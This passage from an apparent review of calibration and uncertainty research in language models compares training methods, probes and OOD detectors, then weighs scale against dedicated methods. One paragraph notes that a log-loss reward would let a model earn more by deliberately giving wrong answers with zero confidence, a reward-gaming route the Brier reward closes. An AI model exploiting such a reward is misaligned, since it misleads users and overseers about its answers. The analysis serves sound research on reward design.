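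These experiments don't show how much a much larger model would gain from the same training. Fu and colleagues' 2026 tests of the Qwen2.5 series suggest that the gain may shrink, since training on self-assessment improved AUROC far less at 32 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. Those models had a different task, judging whether they could answer a question before attempting it, but this result is the clearest evidence here that scale can replace much of what dedicated training adds.

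### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added stated confidence to the usual reinforcement learning reward, which depends only on whether the answer is right. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = C - (q-C)^2,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of that one answer.

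If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$. It then equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This increases with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% scores 0.04 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.45.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work in the same way. An answer honestly given 50% confidence would earn an average of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer given 0% confidence would earn 0. The model could then earn more by giving answers it knows are wrong to questions it is unsure about. The Brier penalty prevents this because it never exceeds 1.

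Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training and confidence measure | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, ECE |
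|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 54% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 54% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness, stated confidence | 63.0% | 50% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, answer probability | 63.0% | 72% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 60% | 0.42 |
| Reward for correctness, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 66% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 58% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration, stated confidence | 62.1% | 69% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 68% | 0.21 |

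The new reward reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. This drop is less impressive than it looks because the model rewarded only for correctness had the same ECE as if it had always claimed 100% confidence, and replacing every stated confidence with 63%, the model's accuracy, would reduce its ECE on this test to zero.

The rise in AUROC from 50% to 69% is better evidence, because no such replacement could produce it. But the ordinary model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 72% without any additional training, so they already contained useful information about correctness that the model's stated confidence did not reflect. On the other six datasets, the new method did better, with 68% against 60%. Its advantage may therefore lie mainly in transfer to new tasks, although its average ECE there was still 0.21.

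The method requires few extra resources from a developer who already uses reinforcement learning with graded questions, while the classifier it outperformed requires a second large model. But the main experiments used only one 7-billion-parameter model and did not include a larger model trained with the ordinary reward. They show that the ordinary reward is a bad choice for calibrated statements, but they do not show that the gap would be as large in a frontier model.

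### Training towards calibrated entropy

Sampling many answers to a question can provide a good estimate of uncertainty, but someone has to pay for all those samples each time. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a model to produce a similar estimate in one attempt. They first sampled several answers to each training question and represented their meanings as embeddings. They built a matrix of similarities between the answers, scaled it so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and computed the entropy

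$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If $n$ answers are completely dissimilar, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the entropy is $\log n$.

Entropy is not a probability of error, so Jenane and colleagues used labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts one into the other. The result, $u_{\text{target}}$, became the target for reinforcement learning. The model saw a question and a fixed answer, reasoned about its uncertainty, and stated a probability $u$ that the answer was wrong. Its reward was

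$$1-\max(0.05,\,|u-u_{\text{target}}|),$$

so estimates within 5 points of the target all earned the full available reward. The answers stayed fixed, so this training could not reduce accuracy.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on trivia and other factual questions. Jenane and colleagues also trained a version with a Brier reward, which compared the stated probability with whether the answer was wrong. They tested both versions on new factual questions and GSM8K mathematics problems.

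| Method | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0% | 51.9% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Original model, reasoning about its uncertainty | 34.2% | 66.2% | 22.3% | 62.2% |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 83.4% | 33.3% | 66.9% |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 81.5% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

Both kinds of training greatly improved discrimination on factual questions, the Brier reward slightly more than the entropy target. The entropy target gave better calibration, especially on GSM8K, where its ECE was 3.2% compared with 33.3% for the Brier reward, even though the two methods ranked answers almost equally well. One mathematics dataset is not enough to show that calibration will usually transfer.

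The entropy target depends on how much the sampled answers differ, so if the model repeats the same mistake, the target gives that mistake a low probability of error. The Brier reward uses whether the answer was actually correct, which may explain its slightly higher AUROC. As with the calibration reward, the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, a limitation that Jenane and colleagues acknowledge.

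Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, point out that a temperature fitted on one dataset often works badly on another, which is a serious problem for general assistants. They fine-tune the model on labelled data with adjustable temperatures for individual tokens, and choose the adjustments that make its predictions on held-out inputs more spread out (higher in entropy). They report good calibration in four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, especially on datasets unlike those used in training.

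However, higher entropy doesn't always mean better calibration. Jin and colleagues selected notably miscalibrated models, and they describe overconfidence as the main problem in such models. More entropy would further lower the confidence of a model that is already underconfident, such as the base models that reasoned through GSM8K problems in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests.

### Models that rarely make mistakes on the training data

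Probes and classifiers need examples of wrong answers, which become harder to find as models improve. To study the case where all the available questions are easy, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, collected 1,000 science and common-sense questions that each of their models answered with over 90% accuracy. A probe trained on these questions learned to predict that the model would answer correctly, and was badly overconfident on harder ones.

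They solve this by making a copy of the model worse. One version uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal signals, and another uses unlearning, which trains the model to forget answers to easy questions. They train a probe on the damaged copy's mistakes and then apply it to the original model, whose accuracy doesn't change. The table compares an ordinary probe with a dropout probe, both applied after the model has answered. The "constant" column is calculated, and gives the Brier score for always using the model's accuracy on that test as the confidence.

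| Model and test | Accuracy | Brier, ordinary | Brier, dropout | Brier, constant | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.186 | 68.5% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.219 | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Phi-4 14B, GPQA | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.232 | 74.1% | 70.8% |
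| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.249 | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Phi-4 14B, MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.218 | 68.3% | 65.5% |

Dropout improved the Brier score in all six rows but lowered AUROC in five. It mainly reduces confidence that was far too high. In four rows, assigning the same confidence to every question would have done better, but choosing the right value requires graded hard questions, which this setting rules out. Dropout also worsened calibration on easy questions. On grade-school science questions, Phi-4's ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.181 with dropout, compared with 0.014 after unlearning.

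Hager and colleagues also looked for an effect of model size at equal accuracy. They kept only the MMLU-Pro questions that all three models answered correctly (780) or all three answered wrongly (656), so each model had an accuracy of 0.543. The Brier score for ordinary probes got worse with each step from 8 to 12 to 14 billion parameters, but it stayed fairly stable for probes trained with artificial uncertainty. They suggest that larger models may be worse calibrated when accuracy is equal, and that their method may therefore become more useful with scale.

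Three models are too few to support a trend. If size had no effect, three different scores would still fall in this order by chance one time in six. The models also come from three developers and differ in training as well as size. Their sizes cover a narrow range, from 8 to 14 billion parameters.

As in the surveys, matching accuracy after the fact can also penalise justified confidence. Here it raised Llama's accuracy from 37% to 54% and lowered Phi-4's from 68% to 54%. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so on the full test the ordinary probes could have had average confidences as high as 82% for Llama, 93% for Gemma and 94% for Phi-4. If each probe gave every answer that same confidence, the Brier scores at an accuracy of 54.3% would be about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.41. Hager and colleagues describe the same pattern, a large increase followed by a small one, and it could arise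 even if the probes were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Cost, gain and scale

Dedicated methods can also make up for size in OOD detection. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that a 1.5-billion-parameter safety classifier with an OOD detector matched or beat a classifier about 20 times larger that had no detector, although all the methods improved with size.

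| Method | Cost | Gain | Does the gain survive at larger scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles of image classifiers (Abe and colleagues) | A full training run for each member, and all members run at test time | Better accuracy and uncertainty than one member | A larger single network of similar accuracy matches it |
| Ensembles of language models (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | Several pretraining runs; cheaper versions lose much of the disagreement | Lower log loss and a signal of missing knowledge | Disagreement shrinks slowly, but most ensembles still lose to a larger model at equal cost |
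| Training on graded answers (Kapoor and colleagues) | From 1,000 graded answers; one to three GPU-days | Better calibration and discrimination than prompting | Tested at 7 to 13 billion parameters; a related method gained only 1 point of AUROC at 32 billion |
| Calibration reward (Damani and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with graded questions | ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and AUROC from 50% to 69% on HotpotQA | Unknown; main experiments on one model with 7 billion parameters |
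| Calibrated entropy targets (Jenane and colleagues) | Repeated sampling and some labels during training, then reinforcement learning | ECE from 42% to 7% and AUROC from 52% to 82% on factual questions | Unknown; one model with 7 billion parameters |
| Entropy maximisation (Jin and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on labelled data | Better calibration, especially on new kinds of data | Unknown; four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
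| Artificial uncertainty (Hager and colleagues) | A damaged copy of the model and 1,000 easy graded questions | Better calibration on hard questions, with little or no gain in discrimination | Possibly, but three models from 8 to 14 billion parameters cannot establish it |
| OOD detector with a safety classifier (Feng and colleagues) | Fitting a detector to the classifier's training data | Detection of more unfamiliar failures | The combination kept improving up to 32 billion parameters |

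## The argument over where research effort should go

Researchers have tested most dedicated uncertainty methods only on fairly small models, so experiments can't yet settle whether work on these methods will still be useful as models grow. People choosing research topics today therefore rely on more general arguments about what scale will solve.

### The bitter lesson applied to safety

The general case for relying on scale comes from an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually prove the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the available computation were fixed, so they try to improve their systems by building in human knowledge. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it becomes available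 over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than a human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but he claims that the gains level off and the approach eventually holds back progress, partly because it takes time away from methods that scale.

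Sutton does not discuss safety or uncertainty, but Ren and colleagues extend his lesson to safety research. They argue that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates strongly with general capability, models will probably improve on it anyway as they become more capable, so safety researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist. They also suggest judging a new technique partly by whether it makes the safety property improve with scale from then on. Once a widely adopted technique does this, researchers can move to other problems.

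Sutton warns against building human knowledge into AI systems, while Ren and colleagues warn against working on problems that scale will solve. Training with a reward for calibrated confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, is a general learning method that can use more computation, so Sutton's lesson gives little reason to object to it. The lesson gives more reason to object to a hand-designed formula for OOD detection.

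### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company might train a larger model and advertise it as safer because it scores higher on TruthfulQA. Among chat models, TruthfulQA scores had a rank correlation of 81% with general capability. About half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability or training compute.

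This need not involve an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues describe three causes: people assume that work by safety teams is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety work in grant applications. In uncertainty research, the Brier score makes this confusion easy because more accurate models usually score better. Ren and colleagues accept that it can be useful for comparing techniques on a single model. But they doubt that researchers would keep following a rule to hold the model constant, which is common in OOD detection, once a benchmark became popular. They prefer measures designed to exclude capability.

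Calibration is a reasonable research topic by their own test. RMS calibration error was only weakly related to accuracy across models, and their conclusion lists calibration among the areas with relatively low correlations. Their results therefore give no reason to rely on scale to improve calibration. They did not test anomaly detection, the broader field that includes OOD detection, because it lacked well-established benchmarks, so their results provide no evidence about OOD detection.

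A low correlation does not justify research either. Ren and colleagues note that most objections to working on calibration are that it is too easy or not important enough. Temperature scaling partly supports the first objection, since it removes much of the miscalibration on familiar data with almost no computation. This objection is weaker for unfamiliar data, where a fitted temperature may no longer work, and it does not apply to discrimination.

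### The case for Bayesian deep learning

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) make the opposing case in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian deep learning instead estimates how plausible every possible set of weights $\theta$ is, given the training data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

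The prior $p(\theta)$ encodes the designer's assumptions before training. The model averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights. If those predictions differ for an input, the training data don't fully determine the answer. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as doubt about what an ambiguous photograph shows, remains even with unlimited data.

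Papamarkou and colleagues argue that very large networks make epistemic uncertainty more relevant, and that the main obstacle to estimating it is the computation required. They expect these estimates to help most where data are scarce, as in fine-tuning, personal data or drug discovery, and where a system should pass uncertain cases to a human expert.

In one example from January 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues gave two assistants the formula of sulfuric acid in a standard text notation and asked whether its name was "osmium tetroxide". Both said yes, Bing Chat with 100% confidence and LLaMA-2-70B with 90%. This shows overconfidence in large assistants, but they do not show that a Bayesian method would have corrected it. They also acknowledge that few researchers have applied such methods to large language models, and that the field needs more convincing applications.

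They concede that if estimating uncertainty takes more computation than making an ordinary prediction, it may be wiser to use that computation for better predictions. This is close to the argument for scale, and it counts against full ensembles, which usually do no better than a larger model using the same amount of computation. It counts less against methods that need less computation, such as the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of a network that has already been trained. This adds no computation to training and afterwards needs about as much as a few passes through the data.

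### Whether more data removes the need

A common objection to Bayesian methods is that modern models have so much data that little epistemic uncertainty remains. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tested this by measuring how the uncertainty changes with the amount of data. One of them, Maurizio Filippone, also co-wrote the 2024 position paper. For $K$ networks or sampled sets of weights, with $H$ for entropy, they define epistemic uncertainty as

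$$\text{EU}(x) = H\Bigl[\frac1K\sum_k p(y\mid x,\theta_k)\Bigr] - \frac1K\sum_k H\bigl[p(y\mid x,\theta_k)\bigr].$$

If one network gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average is 50% each. The average has an entropy of 0.69, while each network's own entropy is 0.33, so the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.37. If both networks give each class 50%, the entropy of the average is still 0.69, but the epistemic uncertainty is zero because the two predictions are the same.

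Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing portions of CIFAR-10 and other datasets. They estimated uncertainty with ensembles, with dropout at test time, and by sampling the models' weights. The uncertainty usually followed a power law, $N^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. They conclude that even a lot of data typically leaves too much epistemic uncertainty to ignore. Uncertainty also fell slowly as models grew. In vision transformers, the exponents for model size were below 0.2 in magnitude, so a model ten times larger would still have more than 63% of the uncertainty.

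These results support Bayesian methods less strongly than they first appear to. Measured uncertainty can be above zero without being accurate or useful, and dropout makes predictions disagree by design, by an amount that depends on the dropout rate. The trends also changed with the method. When Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with a training procedure that favours flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data. As residual networks grew, epistemic uncertainty rose with one method and showed a weak or flat trend with another.

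The test most relevant to large models showed no such trend. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, on increasing amounts of data from two datasets, and the model's estimated uncertainty stayed flat. They think this is because there was so much more pretraining data than fine-tuning data. They may well be right, but if so, the experiment offers no evidence that the estimates track what the model still has to learn from a new task.

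### Disagreement about unfamiliar inputs

In a position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues include OOD inputs among the main reasons to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Two of its co-authors, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Tim Rudner, also co-wrote a paper with Li and colleagues that disagrees. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as unfamiliarity. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian classifier would be certain of its weights and have no epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

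They illustrated this with a Bayesian final layer on a residual network's features, trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary classifier. The demonstration used only three classes, but the theoretical argument does not depend on its size.

Li and colleagues want researchers to decide first whether a system should flag a changed input or handle it correctly, because the two goals can conflict. They do not conclude that scale will solve the problem. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers, improved detection on most of their tests with new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered or unusual images. A hospital that wanted its classifier to work on scans from a new machine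 could be worse off with this method, even if its OOD score improved.

The bitter lesson is easier to apply to particular methods than to a whole subject, so someone can doubt the value of current methods and still think the problem needs research.

### Testing new methods on pretrained networks

Hendrycks and colleagues took a middle position in 2019, arguing that researchers should test new robustness and uncertainty methods on pretrained networks because some methods do not work well with pretraining. Their clearest example, training on wrong labels, concerns robustness rather than uncertainty, but it shows that pretraining can change how useful a method is.

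They replaced a share of the CIFAR labels with random wrong ones and tried two corrections. Forward Correction estimates from the noisy data how often each class receives each wrong label. Gold Loss Correction also uses a small set of trusted labels, here 5% of the data, to make this estimate. The table gives the area under the curve of test error as the share of wrong labels rises from 0% to 100%, so lower is better.

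| Dataset and starting point | No correction | Forward Correction | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9% | 15.7% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4% | 52.6% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1% | 42.8% | 33.7% |

Forward Correction lowered the error of networks trained from scratch by about 3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With pretrained networks, it lowered the error by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it on CIFAR-100. Pretraining with no correction also beat Forward Correction from scratch by a wide margin. A paper that tested only networks trained from scratch would have recommended a method with little value to anyone who could use a pretrained network.

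Gold Loss Correction kept much of its benefit. This may be because the trusted labels contain information about the task that general pretraining cannot supply. The comparison is imperfect, because the pretrained networks with a correction used a learning rate ten times higher than those without. The higher rate may explain part of the harm from Forward Correction, although Gold Loss Correction helped at the same rate.

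Methods that add task-specific information may therefore remain useful longer than methods that compensate for weak features. This rule is tentative because training on self-assessment also adds labels, yet its benefit for discrimination nearly disappeared at 32 billion parameters in Fu and colleagues' tests.

*Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) gives another reason to start from pretrained networks. In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The paper points out that fully supervised ensembles and dropout networks cannot learn from unlabelled inputs. They make worse predictions and give poor estimates of how much uncertainty further labels could remove, so people may label the wrong examples. This problem comes from how researchers apply Bayesian methods, and pretraining on unlabelled data could help to fix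 it.

The advice to use pretrained networks is compatible with the concern about safetywashing if researchers compare the same pretrained model with and without the new method. If they adopt a stronger model and a new method at the same time, any improvement could come from either.

### From a trend to a research priority

Even if calibration or OOD detection improves with scale, it may still need research, because the improvement may be too small or too slow for a particular use. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size or speed of the improvement. If five models of increasing capability miss 50%, 49%, 48%, 47% and 46% of unfamiliar inputs, the rank correlation between capability and detection is perfect, but the best model still misses nearly half. Ren and colleagues also consider how steeply scores rise with capability, which helps, but a steep rise can still end below the level a hospital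 would need.

How quickly calibration improves with scale also matters. If calibration error halves with every tenfold increase in scale, reducing it from 20 points to 2 takes a model about 2,100 times larger. A developer who can only afford to run a small model may never benefit. And if a dedicated method takes one year to develop and scale makes it unnecessary after three, it still helps users for two years.

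A second reason the conclusion may not follow is that post-training often makes a base model's confidence less reliable. If assistants are normally trained with a reward that ignores confidence, making the base model larger does not remove the cause. Researchers still have to design a better reward or find a way to recover the information about confidence that the model retains.

Uncertainty research may also have produced part of the trend. The good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found in large models depended partly on the question format and on examples in the prompt. A larger model may contain better information about its own errors, but users benefit only if someone has found a way to extract it. By the second piece of advice from Ren and colleagues, a technique that makes calibration improve with scale is a success, and that success is not evidence that the research was unnecessary.

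The argument for relying on scale is strongest for methods whose gains disappear on a better model. This happens with Forward Correction on pretrained networks and with ensembles of image classifiers, since a larger single network about as accurate as the ensemble offers much the same benefit. More papers showing such gains only on small, weak baselines would add little for developers who have access to better models. That justifies changing which methods researchers study and how they test them, but it does little to justify abandoning the problem.

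### Better uncertainty estimates and more capable systems

Some safety researchers worry instead that uncertainty research might work too well and make AI systems more capable. Ren and colleagues use the term "differential safety progress" for improvements in safety relative to general capability. They credit Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) with emphasising the related goal of steering AI development towards systems safer than the default growth in capability would produce. They describe that work as a philosophical discussion with limited empirical analysis.

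On this view, a method that improves both safety and capability may not reduce overall risk. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models also had more knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Papamarkou and colleagues, by contrast, present added capability as an advantage. They write in their abstract that Bayesian deep learning can "elevate the capabilities of deep learning", and they expect it to help models learn from less data and choose which examples to learn from.

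The size of this side effect depends on the method. Temperature scaling leaves a classifier's answers unchanged, while ensembles usually make them more accurate. Damani and colleagues' calibration reward had only a small effect on accuracy.

Accuracy may also be too narrow a measure of capability. People can give more work to a system that reliably indicates when it needs help, even if it is no more accurate. The low correlation between accuracy and RMS error shows that the more accurate of the existing models are not consistently better calibrated, but it doesn't show how improving a model's calibration would affect its usefulness.

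Still, waiting for larger models is a poor way to avoid adding capability. A probe or a recalibration step on an existing model would probably add much less capability than a tenfold increase in scale. If developers will build the larger model anyway, the relevant question is how much capability the uncertainty method adds to it. Researchers could start to answer this by comparing the same model with and without the method, and reporting changes in accuracy and in the range of tasks it can complete alongside changes in calibration.
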